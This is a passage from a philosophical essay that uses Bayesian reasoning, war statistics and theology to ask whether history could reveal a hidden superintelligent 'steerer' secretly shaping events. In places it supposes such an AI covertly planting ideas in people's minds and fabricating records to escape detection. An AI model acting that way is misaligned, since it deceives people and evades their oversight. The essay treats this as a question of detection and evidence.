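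$$\frac{90}{100}\times\frac{89}{99}\times\cdots\times\frac{81}{91}\approx 0.33.$$

Chance alone produces this perfect-looking record about a third of the time, so the Bayes factor for steering is only about 3, even if a steerer was certain to spare every grave incident.

The test improves quickly with more data. In the same proportions, the probability that every failure misses the grave incidents by chance falls below 5% at about 270 incidents, with 27 grave ones and 27 failures. With 1,000 incidents, 100 grave ones and 100 failures, it is about 1 in 68,000. These figures are illustrative. A steerer that keeps the total number of failures normal would therefore escape detection by someone who only counts failures, but not by someone who has enough cases and sorts them by what was at stake.

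Failures might also be rarer in grave incidents because people are more careful when more is at stake. If extra care had halved the failure rate in the ten grave incidents, from 10% to 5%, all ten would have ended safely about 60% of the time without a steerer, and the factor would be only about 1.7. The comparison with harmless incidents therefore replaces one baseline with another, which is how much human care should have reduced the risk. This is a serious problem because care makes grave failures rare, leaving few from which to estimate their rate.

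The observers must also decide what counts as grave before they look at the outcomes. Somebody who starts with the failures can nearly always find a definition of "grave" that excludes them. Even an honest investigator who tries twenty independent ways of dividing the incidents, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. The steerer may also disagree with us about which incidents are grave. If it cares mainly about preserving a few scientists, or about preventing anyone from building a rival, sorting incidents by the number of lives at risk would not reveal its work.

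A stable total is also not evidence that anyone is balancing it. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found that the number and size of wars between states looked stable over almost two centuries, even though population, trade and weapons had changed greatly. One explanation he considers is that Europe became more peaceful after 1945 while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and the two trends happened to cancel out. He suggests that events in one region might have helped to cause the change in the others. If so, an observer who looked only at the world total would miss both trends, just as one who counted only the total number of failures would miss the steerer's swaps.

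### Comparing the years before and after

If people know when a steerer began to work, they can use the earlier years as a baseline and observe how dangerous the unsteered world was, rather than having to calculate it. This method is attractive for detecting a superintelligence, which must come into existence at some date unless it arrived from elsewhere.

The debate over the "long peace" since the Second World War is a good example of such a comparison, although its scholars are studying whether war has changed, not looking for hidden agents. Clauset examined 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The rate of large wars roughly halved, from 19 in the 117 years up to 1939, or about one every 6.2 years, to five in the 64 years after that, or about one every 12.8 years.

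To see whether chance could explain this, Clauset kept the dates of the wars and gave each one a size drawn at random from the whole set, so that the simulated world never changed. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939. He also estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it became statistically distinguishable from an unchanging world. Even if no large war at all had broken out after 2003, that point would have come only a few decades sooner.

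One reason for the long wait is that war deaths are distributed very unevenly, with a few wars killing more people than all the others combined. Clauset compares this to a world where people's average height is the same as ours but a few people are as tall as skyscrapers. Observing many small wars therefore doesn't reveal how large the next very large one will be. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the average wait between conflicts with at least ten million casualties at 136 years. If such conflicts occur at a constant rate, a world with no steerer would have about a 60% chance of going seventy years without one. Seventy years without one would therefore be about 1.7 times as likely in a world where a steerer prevented all such conflicts.

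Clauset's 62% is the probability that a peaceful stretch appears *somewhere* in the history. Somebody who knew from other evidence that a steerer had started work in 1940 could test the period since then alone. If 24 large wars fall at random over 181 years, the probability that no more than five of them fall in the last 64 is about 10%. This is a rough calculation that Clauset does not make, and it ignores the bunching of wars. It still shows that knowing the date in advance would make the same five wars mildly surprising, when they look entirely ordinary in a search of every period. The date must come from outside the war record, however, because picking 1940 on the grounds that the wars before it were so terrible would use the same evidence twice.

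*Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026) presents a method for using such outside knowledge. The program looks for times at which the behaviour of a series changes, and applies a penalty for each one it proposes. The penalty is lower near times the user has suggested in advance, so a change there needs less support from the data. Jacobs and Chen tested the method on simulated records of sleep and waking, each with 13 changes to find. When the signal was weak, an ordinary method missed 1.7 of the changes on average and reported 3.4 that were not near any real change. With accurate suggestions, the new method missed 0.5 and reported almost no false changes. With suggestions one to two hours off, it still missed only 1.2.

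They then applied the method to combat deaths from 1816 to 2007, suggesting 1914 and 1939 as dates of change, and it estimated changes at 1913 and 1946. The method doesn't simply return the dates it is given, which is reassuring. In a study of oil prices, none of its estimated changes fell near the political and economic events that the user had suggested.

Other researchers had already found changes in the war record without specifying dates in advance. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also studied 95 wars between states, but they modelled the full range of battle deaths instead of concentrating on the largest wars. They concluded that the distribution had probably changed for the better, most likely in 1950. This need not contradict Clauset, who says his analysis can rule out only a dramatic change. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's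 research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess for the date, but that 1945 and the end of the Vietnam War were also possible. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994.

Even an exact date wouldn't identify the cause. Nuclear weapons, the United Nations and new military alliances all appeared between 1945 and 1950. A University of York account of the work by Fagan and colleagues tentatively attributes the most recent improvement to UN peacekeeping and closer cooperation between countries. Cunen and Hjort (2026), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, consider the proposal that people came to see war as evil instead of natural. A superintelligence's effect would be at least as hard to isolate, because a world that can build one has probably just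 acquired many other powerful technologies, several of which could make it safer or more dangerous.

Observers can sometimes separate these causes by looking for their other effects. Cunen and Hjort do this for the change in moral attitudes by counting words such as "pacifist" in printed texts and checking whether their use shifted at about the same time as the battle deaths. A steerer that defused crises in secret would have no obvious reason to alter what people wrote about pacifism. Observers could also combine the comparison over time with the stakes test. If better engineering arrived in the same year as the steerer, it should make both grave and harmless failures rarer. A fall in grave failures alone would need another explanation, but that could be new safety rules aimed at grave risks rather than a steerer.

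The earlier period must also contain enough cases. An observer who estimates a 10% failure rate from that period and wants to detect a fall to 9% in the later one needs about 10,600 events in each, at the same error rates as above. The total is about four times what an observer who already knew the baseline would need.

### What the observers must have

The mathematical result holds regardless of what anyone knows, but using it requires a known baseline, a recorded outcome, enough comparable cases and untampered records. John Arbuthnot came close to meeting these conditions in 1710, when he argued for divine providence from 82 years of London christenings. Most events that people would want a benevolent steerer to influence are much harder to count than christenings.

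Baselines cause the most trouble, partly because researchers have to choose how to measure them. Clauset points out that dividing war deaths by world population nearly always makes war appear to decline, since the population has grown so fast. Whether this shows a safer world depends on whether wars should be expected to grow with population, and he sees little evidence that they do so in proportion. There may also be no stable baseline to measure. *The Power of Intelligence* notes that the long-run statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when particular events are not, but that in some systems the statistics also drift unpredictably. If the statistics of human history drift this way, the years before a steerer arrived are a poor guide to the years after. If the steerer has been active since before the records begin, there is no earlier period for comparison.

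For steering to show in the statistics, its outcome must also appear in the record. Tegmark's protector god gives people useful ideas in their sleep. Nobody knows how many such ideas people would have without it, and the resulting inventions look like any others. A steerer that cared only about people's private feelings might be able to improve their lives a great deal before the change affected anything a historian could count. Only survivors can count outcomes, which biases the record of any danger that could have killed everyone.

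Finally, the observers' records have to be accurate. In *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023), conflicts between states appear to have become more frequent over two hundred years, but the people who compiled the data may have missed some of the older ones. Accidental omissions like these can create a false trend, and a steerer could use deliberate omissions to hide a real one. It could also add false records. The inequality applies only to recorded outcomes, so a steerer that prevents five accidents in every hundred flights could restore the usual total by inventing five accident reports. It would then have to supply wreckage, insurance claims and grieving relatives for each one, and keep all the independent sources consistent.

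## The view that history already counts against a benevolent steerer

Historians rarely have the baselines and long runs of cases needed to detect a small shift in how crises turn out. A *benevolent* steerer should be easier to test for, because it would want to prevent the worst disasters. A single disaster that it would certainly have prevented is enough to show that no such steerer exists. Philosophers of religion have debated two arguments of this form for decades, one from God's hiddenness (the fact that God's existence is not evident to everyone) and one from the suffering in the world. The argument from suffering applies to a superintelligence much better than the argument from hiddenness.

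### Whether a benevolent agent would hide

The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg gave the argument from *divine hiddenness* its modern form in a 1993 book. *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance* (Lovering, 2004) quotes his summary. Schellenberg argues that if there is a God, he is perfectly loving, and that if a perfectly loving God exists, reasonable nonbelief does not occur. He concludes that since reasonable nonbelief does occur, no perfectly loving God exists, and therefore there is no God.

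"Reasonable" nonbelief meant nonbelief through no fault of one's own. Schellenberg later decided that the focus on fault was a mistake, and he now asks whether the nonbeliever has *resisted* God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* sets out his 2015 version, which in slightly simpler words runs:

1. If God exists, God perfectly loves every finite person.
2. If God perfectly loves them, God is always open to a conscious, two-way relationship with each person capable of one.
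3. If God is always open in this way, no capable person is ever a nonresistant nonbeliever.
4. Some capable people are, or were, nonresistant nonbelievers.
5. So God does not exist.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. The requirement that God be "open" is fairly weak. God need not seek anyone out, but must never do or omit anything that puts the relationship beyond the reach of somebody who tries for it. Schellenberg (2008), in *What Divine Hiddenness Reveals*, appeals to ordinary love, in which a good parent or friend may stand back for a while but does not make contact impossible. For the third premise, he argues that nobody can knowingly take part in a relationship with someone they think does not exist, or start believing just by trying. For the fourth, he points to people who lost their faith against their wishes after honest study, and to people who never had the concept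 of such a God.

This argument doesn't apply to a superintelligence that cares about people without wanting to know them personally. Some theists defend God in the same way, comparing divine love to a surgeon's concern for her patients. Schellenberg thinks this misunderstands perfect love, but a benevolent machine need not love perfectly.

The steered hypothesis includes concealment by definition, so seeing no steerer cannot count against it, but the concealment does lower its prior probability. If only one benevolent superintelligence in ten would choose to hide, then a hidden benevolent one has a tenth of the prior probability of a benevolent one of any kind. How much concealment lowers the prior depends on how good the superintelligence's reasons for hiding would be, and theologians have proposed several reasons why God might hide.

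John Hick thought that God must keep an *epistemic distance*, staying hidden enough to preserve people's freedom. Commentators disagree about whether he meant the freedom to believe, to choose between right and wrong, or to enter into a relationship with God, according to *An epistemically distant God?*, a critique of his view. Michael Murray, whose defence Lovering examines, concentrates on moral choice and compares an obvious God to a mugger. Somebody with a gun in his back hands over his money because no other course is reasonable. Murray argues that certainty of eternal bliss and damnation would affect at least some people in the same way, so they could no longer develop their own character by choosing between good and evil. Richard Swinburne argues similarly.

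Schellenberg answers that firm believers often sin. The apostle Paul had little doubt about God and still found himself capable of wrongdoing. Paytas (2019), in *Of Providence and Puppet Shows*, accepts this answer but draws a different argument from Kant. It holds that people who knew a just God existed could still do wrong, but could never see doing right as a real sacrifice. Kant thought that people discover their freedom when they feel a conflict between duty and self-interest, so people with this knowledge would never learn to act from duty alone.

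These arguments all depend on an agent that hands out rewards and punishments. A perfectly just God presumably must do so, but a superintelligence could announce that it will punish nobody, and people who trusted the announcement would not feel coerced.

A superintelligence that hides to protect human self-determination has a reason similar to one in Hick's *The Problem of Evil* (1963). Hick imagines a world where nobody can be harmed. A murderer's knife turns to paper, and a falling climber floats to the ground. Nature would have no stable laws, so there could be no science, and nobody would need to work, show courage or help anyone else. A superintelligence might fear something milder, that people who knew it would rescue them would stop taking precautions and leave their decisions to it. This fear seems reasonable.

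But Hick objects to a world without real danger, and people would grow careless in such a world whether or not they knew who had made it safe. His argument therefore limits how much any steerer, open or secret, should prevent. It gives no reason to permit the worst disasters, since a world without them would still contain plenty of danger to learn from.

Hick's view of freedom also counts against some of the methods a steerer might use. He compares a person whose choices God has determined to a patient who carries out a hypnotist's suggestions and feels free but is not. The protector god, which gives people ideas in their sleep and preserves their *feeling* of controlling their destiny, is uncomfortably similar to the hypnotist. If it values self-determination itself, it should act on arteries, viruses and bomb fuses and leave people's minds alone.

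Secrecy also isn't the only way to leave people room. Schellenberg argues that God could reveal himself to everybody and still withdraw for a time within the relationship, as believers describe in the "dark night of the soul". A superintelligence could likewise make itself known, promise to step in only to prevent extinction, and otherwise not interfere. Hiding can also do harm. Lovering argues that some people, seeing no sign of God, blamelessly conclude that nothing is right or wrong, and so lose the moral development that Murray wants to protect. A hidden rescuer does comparable damage, because people who never learn how close they came to disaster will think their weapons and laboratories are safer than they are. A benevolent superintelligence might still decide to hide, but we shouldn't assume that it would.

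### What benevolence and indifference predict

In his 1989 argument from evil, Paul Draper asks whether theism or the *hypothesis of indifference* better predicts the pattern of pain and pleasure in the world. On the hypothesis of indifference, no nonhuman person has shaped the lives of sentient beings out of either benevolence or malice. Draper doesn't claim that God and suffering are incompatible.

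Pain mostly helps organisms survive and reproduce. A burnt hand hurts, so we pull it away. But pain also continues when it helps nobody, as when someone is dying of cancer. The hypothesis of indifference roughly predicts this pattern, since evolution favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants, however they feel. A good God would care about the feelings themselves, and would therefore have reasons to break the link between pain and biological usefulness. Draper concludes that the facts are much more probable on indifference than on theism, which in the terms used here is a large Bayes factor against theism. Howard-Snyder (1994), in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, examines each of Draper's supporting arguments and thinks that none of them succeeds.

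Secular Frontier's *Draper on Pain and Pleasure* (2014) points out that Draper's notation leaves out the background knowledge on which the comparison depends. This omission would matter a great deal with a steerer, because God is supposed to have made living things, whereas a steerer normally finds them already there, with their diseases and their capacity for pain. The biology of pain is therefore no evidence against a benevolent steerer. The relevant evidence is later events that it could have changed.

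Smallpox, for example, killed something like 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, before a vaccination campaign ended its natural spread in 1977. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox, a mild disease that milkmaids caught from cows, protects against smallpox. Cowpox had been available to European doctors long before that. A steerer able to put one idea into one doctor's head could have started vaccination generations earlier. This would have taken almost no power and carried almost no risk of discovery, because people would have credited the doctor.

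At least one of these claims about the steerer must therefore be false: that it existed before 1796, that it knew vaccination would work, that it could plant ideas, and that it wanted to save people from smallpox. The history of smallpox can't show which. A defender may give up the steerer's power, its benevolence, its early starting date, or the assumption that it acts against disasters of this size.

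How strongly disasters count also depends on how reliable the steerer was meant to be. Suppose that it prevents a share $f$ of all disasters of a certain size, that an unsteered world would have had $\lambda$ of them on average, and that $k$ actually occurred. If the disasters strike independently, the Bayes factor for steering is

$$(1-f)^k\,e^{f\lambda}.$$

The twentieth century had at least five disasters that killed well over ten million people each: the two world wars, the influenza pandemic of 1918, the Chinese famine of 1959–61, and AIDS. With $k=5$ the factors are:

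| Share prevented | Unsteered world would have had 5 | Unsteered world would have had 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.0009 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

These figures are illustrative, and world wars and pandemics are not really independent (the First World War helped to spread the influenza). The figures still show where the argument is strong. A single disaster rules out a steerer that prevents all of them, whatever the baseline, so this view needs much less data than a search for shifted frequencies. A steerer that prevents nine in ten fits the record poorly on either baseline. Five disasters are weak evidence against a steerer that prevents half, and they even favour it if the natural number, which nobody knows, was ten.

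The best defense of a benevolent steerer is that it is trying to stay hidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Travis Dumsday argues that if God has a good reason to stay hidden, God also has a reason not to intervene systematically, since this would reveal God's existence. Paytas suggests that people would find it too easy to believe in God in a world without seemingly pointless suffering. The protector god lets people suffer for much the same reason.

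I doubt that the need to stay hidden could excuse much of the suffering in history. If a steerer had stopped nine wars in ten since ancient times, people would have no earlier period to compare with and would think wars were naturally rare. Concealment therefore explains why some suffering remains, but not why there is so much. A steerer that can intervene only a few times should also focus on the largest disasters. The two world wars account for well over half of all battle deaths in wars between states over the last two centuries. Preventing those two wars would have spared most of these soldiers, and nobody could have noticed that the wars were missing.

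A steerer's wish to stay hidden also doesn't easily explain why some places suffer so much more than others. Stephen Maitzen makes a similar argument about belief in God. At least 95% of people in Saudi Arabia are theists, against at most 5% in Thailand, and he argues that the usual reasons for God to hide cannot apply twenty times more often to Thais than to Saudis. Culture and politics easily explain the difference. In 1943 perhaps three million people died in the Bengal famine, while nobody starved in Britain. A steerer presumably had no more need for secrecy in Bengal, and no more respect for self-determination there. War, rice prices and colonial policy explain the difference well enough.

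### Reasons that people cannot see

Perhaps the steerer had a reason for permitting these disasters that nobody has thought of. Philosophers developed this answer, *sceptical theism*, mainly in response to William Rowe, who argued in 1979 that since we can find no reason that would justify God in permitting certain horrors, there probably is none. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that failing to see something is evidence that it isn't there only if we would probably have seen it had it been there. You can infer from a glance that there is no elephant in the room, but not that there are no germs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* discusses his best-known comparison, between us and a small child in hospital who cannot work out why his parents let the doctors hurt him. Michael Bergmann says more generally that we have no good reason to think the goods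 we know of are representative of all the goods there are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* defines the position so that an atheist could hold it, and a believer in a steerer can use it too. A beginner who watches a chess program give up its queen shouldn't conclude that the move was a blunder just because he doesn't understand it. A historian might be as far behind a superintelligence in foresight as the beginner is behind the program.

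The beginner, though, knows that the program usually wins, which is evidence of its skill and purpose apart from the puzzling move. Nobody has such evidence about a secret steerer. A superintelligence could also have fewer hidden reasons for allowing harm than God could, because chaos would stop it from predicting the distant future. It could not foresee, for example, that a famine in one century will prevent something worse in the next. Its reasons would have to involve either outcomes it could forecast or goods that people cannot understand at all.

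Sceptical theists disagree about how much their argument shows. Wykstra originally claimed that evil is no evidence against God. He later called this claim "reckless" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and accepted that evil, taken by itself, is some evidence for atheism, but not enough to justify being an atheist. Bergmann seems to hold that evil is no evidence at all.

Bergmann's version also rules out using history as evidence for a benevolent steerer. If we cannot judge how probable the Second World War would be with such a steerer in charge, we cannot judge how probable a narrow escape from nuclear war would be either, since the steerer might have had an unknown reason to let that war happen. Without estimates of these probabilities we cannot calculate a Bayes factor, so anyone who uses this argument to dismiss disasters as evidence against a steerer cannot count lucky escapes as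 evidence for one.

History can be evidence for or against a benevolent steerer even if any course of events is compatible with one. A coin weighted towards heads is compatible with any sequence of throws, but a long run of heads is still evidence of the weighting. Wykstra's later and more modest view allows history to be evidence in the same way. A benevolent steerer might have reasons we don't know for allowing disasters. This possibility makes disasters somewhat less surprising, so they count against such a steerer somewhat less, and escapes from disaster can count in its favour.

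An appeal to unknown reasons can also defend the hypothesis of a malicious steerer. *Skeptical Demonism* compares both perfect goodness and perfect malice with indifference as explanations of the world's mixture of good and ill. Most people would readily reject a perfectly malicious ruler of the world because there is too much happiness. But a malicious steerer might have unknown reasons for permitting happiness, such as the greater misery of losing it later. If we cannot rule out hidden reasons for a benevolent steerer to permit war, it is hard to see how we could rule out hidden reasons for a malicious one to permit peace.

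A further charge is moral paralysis, one of several that *Sceptical theism* (McBrayer, 2015) lists. A doctor who thinks a wise steerer may have had good reason to let an epidemic begin has some reason to wonder whether she should stop it. The steerer could presumably have told her whether to. Theists face this problem too, because we might expect a loving God whose reasons we can't understand to at least assure us that he has some. A steerer can't give that assurance while staying secret.

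### Steerers that the record does not rule out

Two sorts of benevolent steerer escape most of this evidence, because they would not have prevented most of the disasters.

One possible steerer acts only to prevent human extinction. Wars, famines and ordinary pandemics are just as probable with this steerer as without it, so they don't change the odds that it exists. Anyone who proposes such a steerer still has to explain why it let two governments build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, unless it judged that some people would survive even a full nuclear war. Only extinction could refute the hypothesis outright, and nobody would be left to draw the conclusion. The only possible evidence for it is humanity's survival, which is hard to interpret because only survivors can observe it. The world wars and the influenza of 1918 left plenty of survivors to record them, so they can serve as a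 check on this selection effect. The steerer may not be benevolent, since an agent that lets fifty million people die of influenza because the species will recover may be protecting humanity for some purpose of its own.

The other possible steerer began recently. If people built it, it cannot be older than computers, so it had no part in smallpox or the world wars, but the disasters since it began still need explaining. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed over 200,000 people. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, where more than 30,000 died, most without warning. No steerer could have stopped the earthquake, but an anonymous call to the right official might have saved thousands. A steerer that began after the Covid-19 pandemic leaves far fewer disasters to explain, but also much less history in which to find evidence of it.

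These escapes cost something. Write $B$ for the hypothesis of a benevolent steerer and $c$ for the various kinds that it might be. Its Bayes factor against an unsteered history $U$ is an average over the kinds:

$$\frac{P(y\mid B)}{P(y\mid U)}=\sum_c P(c\mid B)\,\frac{P(y\mid B,c)}{P(y\mid U)}.$$

Suppose that four in five benevolent steerers would have prevented the Second World War, and that the fifth would have let history run exactly as it would have anyway. The war then counts against a benevolent steerer by a Bayes factor of one fifth. A defender may reply that he meant only the fifth kind, which fits the record perfectly. But this narrower hypothesis had only a fifth of the original's prior probability, so the final odds are the same. Draper treats theologians' explanations of suffering the same way, by asking how probable each explanation is if God exists.

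Each further condition lowers the probability of a benevolent steerer. If one benevolent steerer in ten would hide, one in ten of those would ignore everything short of extinction, and one in ten of the remainder would have started after 1945, then a steerer that meets all three conditions has a thousandth of the original probability. Some conditions lower it much less. A late start makes almost no difference if the steerer is a machine that people built, because anyone would have expected it beforehand, but it lowers the probability a good deal if the steerer is an ancient extraterrestrial. Indifference to everything short of extinction is improbable in any agent that is supposed to care about people. Estimating these probabilities fairly requires some knowledge of the steerer's aims that does not come from the disasters themselves, and critics of undetectable steerers stress that this knowledge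 is missing.

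## The view that an undetectable steerer should be set aside

A hypothesis can be impossible to refute and still deserve almost no belief. Nobody can prove that an invisible agent did not arrange last Tuesday's weather, but meteorologists lose nothing by ignoring the possibility, and some people would treat an undetectable steerer the same way. Setting the steerer aside can mean leaving it out of explanations of history, or it can mean believing that it does not exist, which needs a much stronger argument.

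### Sober's objection to design arguments

Design arguments infer from the intricacy of living things that an intelligent being made them. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that nobody can say how probable the evidence would be if there were a designer. Whether a designer would have given us the eyes we have depends on what it wanted and what it could make. A designer that wanted animals to see well, and could build whatever it liked, might have left out the blind spot, while one that loved variety might have given every species a different kind of eye. Without independent knowledge of the designer's aims and powers, we can't calculate a Bayes factor for design.

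A defender of design can always assume that the designer wanted exactly the eyes that animals have. Assuming this gives the evidence a probability of 1, but the defender could have made a matching assumption about any other eyes. Sober therefore requires support for such assumptions that is independent of the observations they are meant to explain. William Paley's inference from a watch to a watchmaker meets this requirement because we already know that people like to tell the time and can cut gears.

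The same problem applies to a secret steerer, because how likely an event is under its control depends on its aims and powers. Humanity's survival of the Cold War is likely if the steerer valued human lives, unlikely if it wanted the planet to itself, and no more likely than it would be without a steerer if it cared only about prime numbers. It is circular to infer from our survival that the steerer valued human lives and then cite that survival as evidence that the steerer exists. The objection also weakens the case against a benevolent steerer, because "benevolent" specifies the steerer's aim but not its powers.

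Sober also argues, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, that a hypothesis can make an observation very improbable without being improbable itself, and that evidence favours a hypothesis only in comparison with another. Any particular hand of thirteen cards in bridge has a probability of about 1 in 635 billion. It would be silly to infer from this that the dealer cheated, because every other hand was just as improbable. Suspicion is reasonable only if a cheat would have been much more likely to deal this hand. So a believer in a steerer must show both that history's good luck was improbable and that a steerer would have made it more probable, which requires some idea of what the steerer wants.

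*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) replies that Sober's restriction on extra assumptions would rule out clearly valid everyday reasoning. A possible example is the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears that divers recovered from an ancient shipwreck in 1901. Decades before scholars worked out what it did, they were sure that somebody had made it. Sober could answer that they knew a good deal about Greek craftsmen in general, which is more than anyone knows about a hidden superintelligence. The article still rejects the design argument, but for clashing with the evidence rather than for being untestable.

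A Bayesian could also reply by averaging over the steerer's possible aims. Twenty crises, each with an invented 10% risk of catastrophe, gave a factor of about 8.2 in favour of a steerer that was certain to prevent every catastrophe. If only half of all possible steerers would do so, and the rest would leave crises alone, the factor is 4.6. If one in ten would, it is 1.7. All three factors are above 1, so the evidence still favours steering when the aims are unknown, but less strongly. However, nobody has any basis for choosing between one half and one tenth, and if enough possible steerers would prefer a war, the factor falls below 1.

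The best reply depends on where the steerer came from. People who build a superintelligence know something about what they trained it to do, and they can study how it behaves when it isn't hiding. They can therefore learn about its aims and powers without looking at history, as Sober demands. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a god or an ancient extraterrestrial.

### When the predictions are the same

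Philosophers say that evidence *underdetermines* a choice between theories when it isn't enough to settle that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example. If I know only that you spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, I know that you did not buy six oranges, but you might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. I could find out by looking in your bag. In Bas van Fraassen's best-known example, no evidence could settle the choice, because Newton's physics makes exactly the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed.

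If a steered history would look exactly like an unsteered one, any evidence is equally likely under both, so the Bayes factor is always 1. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 999 on a steerer keeps those odds whatever the record shows. The record can therefore neither support nor refute an undetectable steerer, and the whole dispute is about the prior.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin doubt that rival theories often make all the same predictions, or that it matters much when they do. New instruments change what people can observe, so observations may later distinguish theories that they can't distinguish today. A hidden steerer could easily become detectable this way, since its secrecy might depend on a closed archive or on a cipher that somebody eventually breaks. Laudan and Leplin also argue that evidence can support a theory even if the theory doesn't predict it. For example, what engineers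 have learned from thousands of other fuses supports the ordinary explanation of why one bomb failed to explode. The claim that an agent jammed the fuse predicts the same failure but has no such support.

Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes a rival theory that fits the data already collected from one that agrees on every possible observation. A rival of the first kind can always be invented, and its fit gives no reason to think it equally well supported. For example, someone could propose that a steerer wanted a hundred coin throws to come out in exactly the order they did. This hypothesis makes the result certain, so its Bayes factor against a fair coin is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. But an equally arbitrary steerer could have been invented for each of the $2^{100}$ possible orders. If these steerers share the prior probability equally,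 the one that fits gets $1/2^{100}$ of it, which cancels the whole advantage. Likewise, the hypothesis that a steerer wanted exactly the history we have gains no support from fitting that history perfectly.

When told that rival theories are possible, Philip Kitcher asks for one and then considers whether it is serious. John Earman has produced some serious ones in physics, including a version of Newton's theory that replaces the gravitational field with curved spacetime. The steered hypothesis is a much poorer rival because it takes all its predictions from ordinary history and adds an agent, much as Descartes's evil demon hypothesis predicts the same experiences we would have of an external world. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, dismisses the claim that evidence always underdetermines theory as little more than speculation, based on too crude an account of how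 evidence supports theories. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, observes that scientists still prefer one of two accounts that make the same predictions, and that virtues other than fit with the evidence explain the preference. Simplicity is the virtue people most often cite against hidden agents.

### Whether simplicity is a guide to truth

*Ockham's razor* is the principle that one should not postulate more things than necessary. Sober's entry on the razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026) distinguishes two versions. Suppose ordinary causes $A$ explain an event perfectly well, and someone also proposes a hidden agent $B$. Under the *razor of silence*, one should assert only $A$, while under the *razor of denial*, one should also assert that $B$ is false.

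A historian who explains the end of a crisis without mentioning a hidden steerer does not make the account less probable by leaving the steerer out. If $A$ is the explanation and $B$ is the claim that a steerer exists, $A$ can never be less probable than $A$ and $B$ together. Denying that the steerer exists needs a further argument, because logic alone does not make "$A$ and not $B$" more probable than "$A$ and $B$". Many people who use Occam's razor against hidden agents move from leaving them out to denying that they exist. Lavoisier made the same move in chemistry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, he thought that if chemistry could do without phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, it was "infinitely likely" that phlogiston did not exist. He was right about phlogiston, but his argument did not justify that much confidence.

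Philosophers disagree about whether anything could justify denying that an undetectable steerer exists. According to Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, explaining why people enjoy simple theories and find them convenient is easier than explaining how simplicity can be a guide to truth. Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is evidence of truth, and that this is a basic principle known without experience. Sober thinks appeals to simplicity are legitimate only where background facts about the subject support them.

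In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher prior probabilities. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often *less* probable, because they rule out more. His objection is a problem for people who want to dismiss a steerer. A single intervention would make false the simple claim that no hidden agent has ever changed the course of human history, while the vaguer claim that some agent changed something at some time is easier to satisfy.

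*When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (Huemer, 2009) examines several explanations of why simple theories might be more likely to be true. One starts from the fact that theories can become more complicated without limit. For example, there might be no hidden agents, one, two or any larger number, and the probabilities of these options must add up to 1. They must therefore shrink towards zero as the number of agents grows, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This makes a million hidden agents improbable, but it doesn't show that none is more probable than one, because the probabilities could also start 1/10, 1/2, 1/5 and still add up to 1.

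Another explanation is that complicated theories outnumber simple ones. Suppose you think steering is as probable as no steering, and that there are a thousand equally probable kinds of steerer. Each kind then has a probability of 1 in 2,000, a thousand times lower than the probability of no steerer. This is a good reason to doubt anybody who claims to know exactly what the steerer is like, but it gives no reason to doubt that there is one.

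Huemer prefers an explanation based on the Bayes factor. A simple theory usually fits fewer possible observations, so it gives each of them a higher probability. Suppose a simple theory allows two results, a more flexible one allows four, and each treats its results as equally likely. A result that both allow has a probability of 1/2 under the simple theory and 1/4 under the flexible one, so it favors the simple theory by two to one. The theory of a steerer with unspecified aims is very flexible because it could explain peace or war, so a record that ordinary causes predict well will count against it. But this explanation doesn't apply to an exactly undetectable steerer, because that theory gives every result the same probability as ordinary history does. Huemer argues that none of the explanations he considers extends naturally to two well-known philosophical disputes, and that simplicity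 probably has no evidential value in typical disputes of that kind. The dispute over an exactly undetectable steerer looks like one of them.

Kevin Kelly defends the razor differently, as the most efficient route to the truth. He argues that someone who starts with the simplest theory, and abandons it only when the evidence requires it, avoids needless changes of mind. The notebook entry *Occam's Razor* expresses doubts about how Kelly and his collaborators define "complexity" and "faster". Even if they are right, their defence assumes that evidence that distinguishes the theories will eventually arrive, and it never will if the steerer is exactly undetectable.

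Hidden causes are not always suspect, though. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit, and Adams and Leverrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling it. Astronomers pointed a telescope at the place Leverrier had calculated and found Neptune. They later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which did not exist. Both proposals added one object to the solar system, so they were equally simple in that respect, but astronomers could test them by looking. A hidden steerer with no known aims can't be tested this way, because there is no particular place to look.

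### Luck that people select afterwards

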